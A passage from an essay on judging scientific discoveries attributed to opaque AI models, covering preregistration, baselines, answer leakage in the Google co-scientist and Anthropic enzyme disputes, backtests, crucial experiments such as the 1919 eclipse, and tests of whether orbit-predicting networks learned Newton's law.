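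2. Record every candidate. The developers list all the models or hypotheses that their system produced and explain how they picked one. Otherwise a lucky winner can look like the only entrant.
3. Fix the predictions, with probabilities. "This alloy may crack under heavy load" fits any outcome. "This alloy will crack below 400 megapascals, with probability 90%" does not.
4. Choose a simple baseline, such as a rule of thumb or the average of past results, and register its predictions too. This prevents the model from getting credit for what anyone could have guessed.
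5. Set the pass mark. The record states the score, the margin over the baseline and what happens to a sample that breaks in its clamp. Without it, the developers could decide afterwards that seven out of ten was a success.
6. Have outsiders collect the data. A laboratory with no stake in the outcome picks alloys from an agreed range and tests them without seeing the predictions. This prevents the developers from choosing easy cases, and it prevents the testers from reading a doubtful hairline crack in the model's favour.
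7. Report all results, including failed, unclear and abandoned tests, so that nobody can publish only the successes.

None of these steps requires anyone to follow the model's reasoning. But since nobody can read the model to find its weak points, the outside laboratory needs a wide range of alloys and its own knowledge of what makes metals crack.

### Counting the candidates

A model that flips coins gets ten calls out of ten with probability $1/2^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. If a developer makes 200 such models and reports the best one, the probability that at least one has a perfect score is

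$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1024}\right)^{200} \approx 0.18$$

At least one of them will get nine or more right about 88% of the time.

When the alloy model was the only candidate, a perfect score raised the probability that it was right from 5% to 95%. Suppose instead that the developer has 200 candidates, with a 5% chance that one of them is right, and that the wrong ones' predictions are no better than coin flips. If the developer reports that the best candidate got a perfect score, the probability that it is right is only about 8%.

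The simplest remedy is to test the winner on ten fresh alloys. The other 199 candidates then no longer matter, because the developer chose the winner before anyone tested those alloys. A second perfect score would raise the probability to about 97%. If fresh alloys are scarce, the checkers can make the first test longer. With 18 alloys, the chance that any of 200 candidates guessing by coin flip gets a perfect score falls below one in a thousand. That is only eight more alloys than a test of a single model requires, because each extra alloy halves the expected number of candidates that score perfectly by luck.

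Attempts are not always easy to count. Networks that differ in one setting may make nearly the same predictions, so 200 of them can amount to a handful of independent attempts. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had a language model propose theories from memory for the same question, and it soon produced almost nothing but duplicates. The record should also include attempts that developers never name, such as a training run they stop early or a prompt they reword after a disappointing answer.

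### Simple rivals

Checkers can score predictions that come with probabilities by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. A model that gives 90% to the outcome it favours, and is right nine times out of ten, gets 0.09. If 80% of the alloys in the test crack, someone who knows only this and says 80% every time gets 0.16, so the model should be compared with that score, not with 0.25. Subtracting the model's score from 0.16 puts a number on Musgrave's comparison with the best rival theory.

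Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) made a comparison of this type in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Biologists perturb a gene by turning its activity up or down, then measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. The paper tested seven deep-learning models, including five foundation models, which their developers had first trained on measurements from very large numbers of cells. The data came from a leukaemia cell line in which experimenters had turned up 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then used them to predict the results for the other 62 pairs.

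The baseline was addition. If $y_0$ is a gene's normal activity on a logarithmic scale, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are its activity after perturbing gene A or gene B, the baseline predicts

$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_0 + (y_A - y_0) + (y_B - y_0)$$

None of the seven models had a lower error than the sum of the two genes' separate effects. A sum can't represent an interaction, in which two genes together have an effect that their separate effects would not suggest, so the models could have done better there. But they were no better at finding interactions than a second baseline, which predicted that nothing would change.

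Without the baselines, a biologist might have concluded from the networks' successes that they had learned how genes regulate one another. Miller and colleagues (2025) dispute the general lesson, arguing in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that the usual error measures are bad at separating good predictions from uninformative ones, and that networks outperform the baselines on better measures. They may be right about the measures, but both groups worked with existing data, and a choice of measure is more convincing when researchers make it before they know which side it favours.

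### Protein structures and sealed answers

Structural biologists have tested predictions blind since 1994 in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years. Laboratories that have just worked out a protein's structure, or are about to, give the organisers its amino acid sequence but hold back the structure. The organisers publish the sequence, and teams have from a few days to a few weeks to submit predicted structures. Each team may submit up to five predictions per target but must name one as its first choice. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures without knowing which team made each prediction.

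The main score for single proteins, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom). The score is the average of the four:

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, had informally treated a score of about 90 as comparable with experiment. On the hardest targets, which resembled no known structure, the best team's median had stayed around 40 for about a decade, but AlphaFold 2 reached 87. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best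 method.

The assessors could reach this verdict without knowing how the network worked. The structures were unpublished, so no team could have trained on them. Earlier rounds had shown what other methods could do, and there were too many targets for luck to be a likely explanation, even with about a hundred teams competing. CASP does not require teams to freeze their software or disclose how many structures they generated for each target, but this matters little because teams must commit to a ranking before they know the answer.

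The latest round with published assessments, CASP16, took place in 2024. The organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, reports no significant change in accuracy for single proteins, because predictions for most of them probably already agree with experiment as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. For RNA, another molecule that folds, deep learning did no better than older methods, and both did very badly on targets without a known relative.

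CASP16 also asked teams to predict how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. According to *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein-Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, thirty groups took part, and the best averaged 0.69 out of 1 for the molecule's position. The assessors ran AlphaFold 3 automatically as a baseline, and it scored 0.80. Predictions of how tightly the molecules bind were much worse. On a scale where 0 means a random ranking and 1 a perfect one, the best result was 0.42, while measurement error limited the achievable score to about 0.73. The field can therefore be far from matching experiment on one question about proteins even when one company's network comes close on another.

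CASP's targets are proteins whose structures laboratories have managed to determine, so they tend to leave out proteins that keep changing shape. A high score is therefore evidence only about proteins like the targets.

### How answers leak

A scientific idea is harder to keep secret than a set of atomic coordinates, because people describe it in drafts, talks and grant applications long before they publish it. If a system proposes that idea, its success counts as use-novel only if the idea was not already in its training data or other inputs.

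The most obvious way for the answer to reach a language model is through its training text, which includes enormous collections of papers, patents, theses and web pages. The developer's stated cutoff date gives outsiders only a rough guide to what the model has seen, since later rounds of training may include newer documents. A prompt can also reveal the answer. Scientists who already know the solution may attach the one paper that matters, or phrase the question so that only one reply makes sense.

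Collaborators are a third way the answer can reach the system. A laboratory may upload unpublished work to a commercial model, whose provider may train on it, and the people directing a machine's search may have heard about a result from colleagues. If the system can search the web during the test, it may find the answer or a news story about it.

Even a small chance of leakage greatly weakens the evidence from a perfect score. In the example of the single alloy model with a prior of 5%, if there is a 5% chance that the ten results leaked, in which case the model passes whether it is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio falls from 357 to about 7.5. The probability that the model is right after a perfect score falls from 95% to about 28%. A longer test would not help much, because if the answers leaked, the model would pass a long test as easily as a short one.

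### Google's co-scientist and the stolen tails

In February 2025 Google announced AI co-scientist, a system in which several language-model agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. One of its first successes concerned cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA found in bacterial genomes that travel between cells in virus-like particles. A cf-PICI makes its own particle head but takes the tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. A phage's tail determines which bacteria it can enter, and most tails fit only a narrow range. Yet nearly identical cf-PICIs occur in several species of bacteria, and José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their teams at Imperial College London had spent years finding out why. Their answer, which they had not yet published, was that cf-PICIs can join with tails from many phages.

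In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution*, Penadés and colleagues (2025) describe putting their research question to Google's co-scientist. Two days later it returned five ranked hypotheses, and the top-ranked one matched their result. Penadés asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said no.

The researchers had helped the system considerably, though, by giving it a one-page briefing and two papers, including their own 2023 report on cf-PICIs. That report's title already stated that the elements steal phage tails to spread in nature. Le Page (2025) pointed this out in New Scientist's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists "superpowers"?* and added that in 2023 the team still believed that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages in the same cell. Penadés agreed that all the pieces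 had been published, though in different places.

Nobody has shown that the experimental result itself leaked. But the answer was only a short step from the prompt and the papers, so the machine's success is less surprising than the comparison of years with two days suggests. Still, the experts who wrote the 2023 report had not taken that step quickly, apparently because of an assumption that the machine did not make. It would help to have a baseline, in which phage biologists from other laboratories, or an ordinary language model, received the same briefing and papers. The share who named a wider choice of tails would give an estimate of how probable the right answer was without any special ability. The test would also need more than one question, because people who knew the answer had chosen this one.

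### Anthropic's enzyme and the Copenhagen group

The next dispute began on September 23 with Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), which says the company's model made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. About 950 Claude agents, which could write and run their own programs, had spent 21 hours looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026), the search went from more than 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidate systems and finally to 20 detailed reports. One report described an enzyme in jumbo phages, which have unusually long genomes. The enzyme's gene lay beside a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats.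 Anthropic named the system ART.

A 2021 article in the Journal of Virology had already described such an enzyme in a phage called MarsHill, along with the non-coding DNA next to it, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. Anthropic acknowledged that the enzyme was known, but claimed to be the first to recognise the repeats and to connect them with the enzyme and the partner gene.

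Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he had found the same enzymes in 2022 and that his group called them "jumbotrons". He had not published the work but had shared much of it with Claude. According to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the shared material included drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on jumbotrons, and an analysis of data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria. Anthropic's agents had used data from the same experiment to show that the repeats produce large amounts of RNA. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, Mestre says Claude could also read his laboratory's shared folders and its e-mails with collaborators.

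Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre accepts that he can't prove otherwise. He told CNN, whose report ran as Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he finds it more plausible that people who knew the subject guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. The overlap in data does little to settle the question, and Mestre acknowledged that coincidences happen. Independent researchers might well choose the same experiment, because measuring viral RNA during a jumbo-phage infection is an obvious step once someone suspects that the repeats produce RNA.

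The idea could also have reached the machine by a route other than private chats. Mestre is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers these enzymes among others. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after the first filing, so the sequences may have been public for some time. A list of enzymes would not by itself reveal the repeats, however. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told The New York Times that many people in the field knew of the systems. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein pointed out that four of the six authors at Anthropic are senior molecular biologists.

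The prompts would be the easiest part to check, but Anthropic's report did not give their exact wording. The company's scientists supplied five example enzymes. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that the instructions mentioned unknown partner genes next to the enzyme but did not mention repeats, and that an agent noticed the repeats when it read the DNA as plain text.

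In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues base their case on the session transcripts, and also report signals inside Claude that respond to repeated DNA. If outsiders can read the complete transcripts, they can check whether anyone steered the agents towards the repeats during the search, but not what Claude had learned in training. The internal signals are evidence that Claude can detect repeats, but they don't rule out that it also had a hint about where to look.

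Whether the answer leaked affects what people should believe about Claude more than what they should believe about the virus. Anyone can look up the DNA and count the repeats, though what the system does in the phage is unknown and nobody has shown that it can edit genes. But a leak would make the find much weaker evidence that Claude can make other discoveries, the kind of evidence that gallium and scandium gave for Mendeleev's method.

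A rerun with a model trained before Mestre first used Claude in 2023 would remove one route, but a model that old probably could not do the search. The other 19 reports may offer a better test. If Anthropic registered the reports' claims, and no laboratory had already studied those systems, later experiments on all 19 would give a success rate for the method that did not depend on what happened in Copenhagen.

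### Backtesting theories on later papers

A machine can produce theories much faster than laboratories can test them with new experiments. In a backtest, a system with knowledge only up to a past date predicts results that scientists published after that date. Those results already exist, so the test takes days instead of years.

Jansen and colleagues ran a large backtest of Theorizer, a system that reads up to 100 papers on a question and writes theories. Each theory consists of one or two laws, such as "A increases B", and the conditions under which they should hold. People can read these laws, but nobody could retrace how the system arrived at nearly 3,000 theories. The questions came from research on AI and language processing. The team told one version of the system to aim for accuracy and another to aim for novelty, and ran each both with the literature and from the language model's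 memory alone. The versions with the literature could read papers up to June 2025.

A language model then wrote roughly five predictions for each law and specified what kind of experiment would test each one and what result would count against it. It searched papers from July to December 2025 for such experiments and rated each paper as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant.

| Aim of the theories | Source of knowledge | Predictions supported, where tested | Laws with at least one test |
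|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Literature | 90% | 51% |
| Accuracy | Memory alone | 88% | 45% |
| Novelty | Literature | 61% | 16% |
| Novelty | Memory alone | 34% | 4% |

For theories that aimed at novelty, reading the literature seems to have made a large difference, but the figures rest on only 121 and 34 laws. If each law were a separate pass or fail, the true rate behind the 34% could easily lie between about 18% and 50%. The comparison also mixes two advantages, because the model's own knowledge stopped in June 2024 and the version with the literature had both the papers and an extra year of results. Testing a version that could read only papers from before June 2024 would separate the two.

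Most of the novel laws had no test. Among those based on the literature, 84% made no prediction that a later paper addressed. The share of the total that would hold up therefore ranges from about 10%, if all of these were false, to about 94%, if all were true. The untested laws are unlikely to resemble the tested ones, because researchers tend to test ideas they already find plausible. A prospective test avoids this problem by having outsiders draw predictions at random and run the experiments, but it costs much more.

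Publication bias inflates a backtest's success rate. Suppose a law's predictions come true in half of all experiments, and scientists publish 90% of the successes but only 30% of the failures. Then 75% of the published results will support the law. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that unreported negative results make contradictions harder to find, but a backtest can't measure how many there were. Only a list of experiments that researchers registered before running them would reveal the unreported ones.

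The highest scores in the table may be the least informative. Theories generated for accuracy scored almost as well when the model worked from memory as when it had the literature, which suggests that many of their predictions were safe. Almost any half-year of AI research will support a law such as "models trained on more relevant examples make fewer errors". AI papers also usually report that a new method beat the old one, so a baseline that always predicted an improvement would probably score well too. The study compares versions of Theorizer with one another but has no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 90% required skill.

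The language model's estimates support the same conclusion. It estimated that 76% of the predictions from the novel, literature-based laws would hold, and 61% did. Its estimate for the novel laws from memory was 67%, about twice the actual share. Its estimates for the safe laws were slightly too low. Checkers who relied on these estimates would therefore have been wrong mainly about the novel laws.

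A backtest also goes out of date quickly. Once the papers from late 2025 enter the training text of later models, the same test may measure recall of the results instead of prediction. Each new generation of models must be tested on papers published after its own training cutoff, and at the current pace of releases those papers may cover only a few months of science.

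## Crucial experiments between a machine's theory and its rivals

A theory can pass many preregistered tests and backtests and still be no better supported than its rivals, because they may make the same predictions. To choose between them, scientists need a crucial experiment, one for which the theories predict clearly different outcomes. In 1850 the French physicist Léon Foucault compared the speed of light in air and in water. The particle theory of light predicted that light would travel faster in water, while the wave theory predicted that it would travel slower. Foucault found that it traveled slower, which seemed to settle the question in favor of the wave theory.

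### Duhem's objection

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, argued in 1906 that no experiment can decide such a question by itself. His argument has four steps:

1. A theory yields a prediction about a measurement only in combination with auxiliary assumptions, for instance that the instruments work properly.
2. If the measurement contradicts the prediction, at least one member of this bundle is false.
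3. Logic does not determine which member it is.
4. The experiment therefore refutes only the bundle, and anyone who wants to keep the theory can give up one of the assumptions instead.

Duhem also denied that refuting one theory establishes its rival, since the truth may be a third theory that nobody has proposed yet. Foucault's experiment is a good example, because physicists now think that light also comes in discrete quanta, which neither of the two theories allowed for.

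A failed prediction can still count heavily against a theory, even though the premises are hard to dispute. Suppose a theory has a 50% chance of being right and the instruments have a 90% chance of being sound. If the theory is right and the instruments are sound, the prediction comes true. Otherwise, it fails half the time. After a failure, the theory's chance of being right drops to 9%. If technicians had first tested the instruments and raised their chance of being sound to 99%, the same failure would have lowered the theory's chance to 1%.

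### The eclipse of 1919

General relativity predicts that starlight grazing the edge of the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. If light has weight but space is not curved, the figure is 0.87, which astronomers at the time called the Newtonian prediction. It was also possible that light did not bend at all. Two British expeditions photographed stars near the Sun during the eclipse of May 29, 1919, and compared their positions with those in photographs of the same stars taken at night. One team took two telescopes to Sobral in Brazil, and the other took one to Principe, an island off West Africa.

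Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, converted the published errors into modern standard deviations, called error units here:

| Telescope | Deflection (arcseconds) | Distance from Einstein's prediction | Distance from the Newtonian prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.3 error units | 6.2 error units |
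| Principe, astrographic | 1.61 ± 0.45 | 0.3 error units | 1.6 error units |
| Sobral, astrographic | 0.93 or 1.52 | no error stated | no error stated |

The third telescope caused a dispute that has lasted for decades. Its eclipse photographs came out blurred, probably because the Sun's heat had distorted the mirror that fed the image into it. Daniel Kennefick's *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007) quotes the expeditions' report, which said it was difficult to tell whether the heat had changed the scale of the photographs or only blurred them. If the scale had changed, the deflection was 0.93 arcseconds, close to the Newtonian prediction. If it had not, the deflection was 1.52, closer to Einstein's. A single auxiliary assumption thus determined which theory the photographs supported, and the astronomers set them aside.

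In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour accused Arthur Eddington, who led the Principe expedition, of bias in favour of Einstein. But *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) points out that it was Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, who decided to drop the plates, not Eddington. Dyson consulted Charles Davidson, who had been at Sobral, and did not share Eddington's enthusiasm for the theory. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody add that Earman and Glymour confused the scatter among the plates with the total error of their average, which also includes faults common to all the plates. Even with Earman and Glymour's error figure, adding the discarded plates gives a combined deflection of 1.82 ± 0.16, which differs from Einstein's prediction by less than half the stated error and from the Newtonian one by almost six times that error. This average is only a rough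 guide because it assumes that the telescopes' errors were independent.

The philosophers Deborah Mayo and Robert Hudson disagreed about what the episode implies for use-novelty. The astronomers had inferred the distortion from the same plates they then rejected, so those plates were not use-novel evidence for it. Mayo held that this was not a problem, because what matters is whether a claim has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. Hudson defended use-novelty against her in a 2003 article about the eclipse, and she replied in the same journal.

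Mayo seems to be right that the rejection of the plates should be judged by whether the astronomers would also have rejected them if they had given 1.75. The observers noticed the blur while still in Brazil and stayed until July to take comparison photographs with the same telescope, which suggests that they would have. Still, the American astronomer W. W. Campbell remarked in 1923 that the logic of the weighting was not "entirely clear", since Eddington's few plates also had poor images. Dyson accepted that the 1919 results had no hidden systematic error only after the 1922 eclipse gave a similar deflection. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) reports that later measurements of the plates from the good Sobral telescope gave virtually the same value with errors 40% smaller.

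### When the theory that failed is unreadable

Astronomers in the 1840s found that Uranus strayed from the orbit they had calculated with Newton's theory. They kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. Because they could follow the theory, they could use the errors to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune there.

If the alloy model predicts that a sample will crack at 400 megapascals and it cracks at 450 instead, its users can't work backwards like this, but they can run the model again with slightly different inputs. They may find that it would have predicted 450 if the grains were a tenth smaller, which is a good reason to measure the grains again. But this works only for quantities the model takes as inputs. If hydrogen in the metal caused the discrepancy and the model has no input for hydrogen, more runs won't reveal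 the cause.

Retraining makes it harder to say which theory failed. When astronomers added Neptune, anyone could see that Newton's law of gravity had stayed the same. If developers retrain a network with the failed sample included, every number in it may change. Even without new data, a different training run can produce an equally valid model "with an entirely different internal decomposition", as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes. If the developers present each retrained network as the same theory with a small correction, no failure will count against it.

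Checkers should therefore treat a retrained model as a new theory unless they have evidence that it behaves like the old one. It has been adjusted to fit the failed sample, and the old model's successes don't yet count as evidence for it. Retraining may have barely changed the predictions, which checkers can test by running both versions on thousands of possible alloys. If the two agree closely except on alloys like the failed sample, most of the old evidence still applies, because it supports predictions that both versions make.

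A frozen version prevents developers from replacing the theory unnoticed, but it doesn't show whether the theory or an assumption was at fault. To find out, the laboratory has to test the assumptions separately. It can measure a reference sample of known strength on the same machine, before and after the test. The 1919 astronomers similarly photographed a different field of stars at Principe and at Oxford to check whether the telescope's scale had changed. People can run such tests without understanding the theory, but they have to understand the instruments, and they may not if, say, a neural network measures the grains.

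Preregistered rules for discarding data limit the excuses either side can make. The eclipse expeditions knew before they left that temperature changes might affect their mirrors, so they could have written down how much blur would disqualify a plate. But no list covers every fault. When an unexpected one appears, someone who does not know which theory the sample favours should decide whether to discard the sample.

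### Choosing an experiment by disagreement

A reader of two theories can often see where they ought to differ. If people can't read the theories, they can still query both of them about a large number of possible experiments and run the one on which the predictions differ most, relative to the measurement error. If the machine's theory predicts $f(x)$ for experiment $x$, its rival predicts $g(x)$, and the error has standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, the gap in error units is

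$$d(x) = \frac{|f(x) - g(x)|}{\sigma(x)}$$

Suppose that the error is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the usual bell curve, and that the measurement gives $y$. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of the machine's theory is then

$$\log LR = \frac{(y-g)^2 - (y-f)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If the machine's theory is right, $y$ equals its prediction $f$ plus a random error, and the expected log likelihood ratio is $d^2/2$, where $d$ is the gap between the two theories' predictions in error units. A gap of two gives an expected log ratio of 2, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 7. A gap of five gives 12.5, or a ratio of about 270,000. Widening the gap from two to five also reduces the chance that the result will favour the wrong theory from 16% to 0.6%.

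Three alloys show why the error matters. The strengths and errors are in megapascals:

| Alloy | Machine's prediction | Rival's prediction | Measurement error | Gap in error units | Expected log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 410 | 430 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 600 | 700 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 500 | 550 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 |

Alloy C gives a much better test than alloy B, even though the predictions for alloy B are the furthest apart. The laboratory would need six or seven independent measurements of alloy A to get as much evidence as alloy C gives. Repeating a measurement does not help against an error that is the same every time, such as one caused by a badly calibrated gauge.

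Two of the telescopes used in 1919 provided tests of about these two strengths. The two predictions differed by 0.88 arcseconds, which was about five standard errors for the 4-inch telescope at Sobral and two for the one at Principe. The Principe result favours Einstein's prediction by a likelihood ratio of only about 4, while the 4-inch result favours it by about 80 million.

No one should believe the larger figure, because it assumes that the only error was random. If there was a 1% chance of an undetected fault that could have produced any value between 0 and 3 arcseconds, the ratio falls from 80 million to about 290. Once the gap is large, scientists gain more by looking for faults in the instrument than by widening the gap.

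A program that searches a million imaginary alloys for the biggest disagreement between two models will tend to find strange alloys, for which one model gives an absurd answer. A theory that predicts these better may be no better on ordinary alloys, so the supporters of each theory should agree beforehand on the range in which it is supposed to work. Querying models also compares theories only on questions that both can answer. Before 1915, for example, nobody could have discovered the bending of starlight by comparing two programs that only predicted the orbits of planets.

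Statisticians have chosen experiments to separate rival models since at least the 1960s, and machine-learning researchers have long selected data for which a group of models gives conflicting predictions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for when to stop. The procedure starts with a set of candidate models that all fit the existing data and picks an intervention, a deliberate change to the system, for which at least two candidates predict different results. Once someone has carried out the intervention, the procedure discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong, then repeats. It stops when no intervention below a set cost would separate the remaining candidates. If the true model was in the original set, every remaining candidate makes the same predictions as the true model for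 all interventions within that limit, even though nobody knows which candidate is the true one.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tried this on networks that classify images of three coloured digits. In the training images, ink colour corresponded to the size of the digit, so a network could use either shape or colour. Networks trained on 60,000 images made no errors on new images of the same type. When the experimenters changed a single digit, however, the networks' answers differed from the correct labels for the shapes in 26% of cases, the same rate as labels based on colour alone. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 changes per image to certify what a network was responding to.

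The guarantee fails if none of the candidates is true, which was Duhem's point about a third theory. Some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, and the procedure could then issue a false certificate without warning. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these false certificates. Scientists who test a machine's theory against known rivals could reserve part of their budget for random experiments, since an experiment chosen to separate two theories may miss an error they share.

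### Where the rivals come from

The obvious rivals to a machine's theory are the established theory and simple rules of thumb. Less obviously, the method that produced the machine's theory can also produce rivals to it. Developers usually judge a network by its score on held-out data, which resemble the training data but were not used in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. They found that such models could behave very differently on stress tests, which use inputs designed to reveal particular weaknesses. The models sometimes differed only in the random numbers that started their training.

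D'Amour and colleagues distinguished this problem from the more familiar one of distribution shift. Networks trained in the same way often failed differently, which suggests that the data left open which pattern a network would learn. If the data were simply wrong for the task, the networks should have failed in the same way. The researchers found examples in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, genomics and predictions from health records.

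*Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports the same problem in finance. It treats the choice of optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers, as one factor that determines which of several equally accurate models training produces.

Underspecification is useful for designing a crucial experiment. The developers can retrain the alloy model twenty times, keep the versions with equal scores, and look for alloys where their predictions differ. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a more deliberate method, which trains several models to perform equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. The number of models that can meet both requirements roughly measures how much the data leave undecided.

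Retraining can't supply every rival theory. A position paper on scientific discovery, *Position* (2026), distinguishes the existence of many good predictors from a problem with the measurements themselves. Scientists often measure a stand-in for what interests them, and different hidden processes can produce the same measurements. Suppose a dark patch in an X-ray image of a metal could be a crack or a harmless impurity. Twenty networks trained on such images might all predict the patches correctly, but comparing the networks would never reveal whether the patches were cracks or impurities. Someone would have to think of an impurity as a possibility and cut the metal open to check.

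### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits had learned the law behind them. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the bodies' positions at regular intervals as sequences of numbers. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next position. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers. For systems not in its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

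In Newtonian mechanics, a system's future follows from its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets that paired each orbit with a number calculated from its state. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and examined the copies' predictions for other orbits. If the network had organised orbits by their Newtonian state, the copies should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. But they often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

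A second test concerned force. Newton's law states that the force between two bodies is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on examples of the correct forces, had it predict others, and used symbolic regression to find a formula that matched its predictions. On five different samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part.

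The failure might have been due to the test, so they also ran it on a simple model that received the true state of each system. For this model, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the samples were large enough and the search for formulas worked.

The accurate orbits were not evidence that the network had learned Newton's law, because it could have predicted them without the law. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet moved in an ellipse. A program that fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues the curve would do about as well as one that calculates forces. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations of the network's accuracy is therefore close to 1, however many such orbits it gets right. The force test was closer to a crucial experiment, because the two explanations imply different results.

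Vafa and colleagues' result still depends on the auxiliary assumption that extra training on forces would bring out the law if the network had learned it. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the network's failure to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. It learned only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances it could hardly have calculated gravity.

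Liu and colleagues gave transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training. What the networks learned then depended on how many past positions they could use. Simple formulas could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from the internal activity of a network that could use 100 positions, but they recovered the force less well. The reverse was true for a network that could use only two. The network that fitted ellipses was also more accurate over long periods, because noise disturbed it less. Developers choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that relied less on Newtonian forces.

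Both groups could look for Newton's law only because they already knew it, and both acknowledge this limitation. A biologist with an opaque model of an unknown process has no correct law to compare it with. But a crucial experiment might distinguish the two kinds of orbit model without that knowledge. Suppose something knocks a planet off course. A model that works from the last two positions should recover as soon as it has two positions from after the collision. A model that fits a curve to the last hundred positions would keep using some from the old orbit, so its predictions should be wrong for longer. People could think of this test if they merely suspected that the models use different numbers of past positions.

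### Machines that choose their own experiments

Jan Żytkow and colleagues connected a discovery program to laboratory equipment in 1990, which King describes as the first time an AI system controlled such equipment directly. King's team later built Adam, a robot that studied the genes of yeast. Adam stored rival hypotheses as logical statements, for example that a certain gene carries the instructions for a certain enzyme. If that hypothesis is true, yeast without the gene should grow poorly unless it receives the substance that the enzyme helps to make. Adam worked out what each hypothesis predicted, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, grew the yeast and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

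King's team reported in Nature in 2004 that choosing experiments this way cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest one, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. People could read Adam's hypotheses, but Adam chose experiments based on the hypotheses' predictions, so the same method could work for theories that nobody can read.

Many automated laboratories aim to find a useful drug or material rather than to decide between rival theories. Eve, the team's next robot, searched for promising drugs, and King sees it as the forerunner of today's self-driving laboratories, in which each round of results determines the next experiments. Such a laboratory might look for the strongest alloy by testing the ones its model predicts will be strong. If a rival model makes similar predictions for those alloys, the search can succeed without producing any evidence about which model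 is right. To get that evidence, the laboratory would sometimes have to test an alloy that both models predict will be weak, because their predictions of its strength differ.

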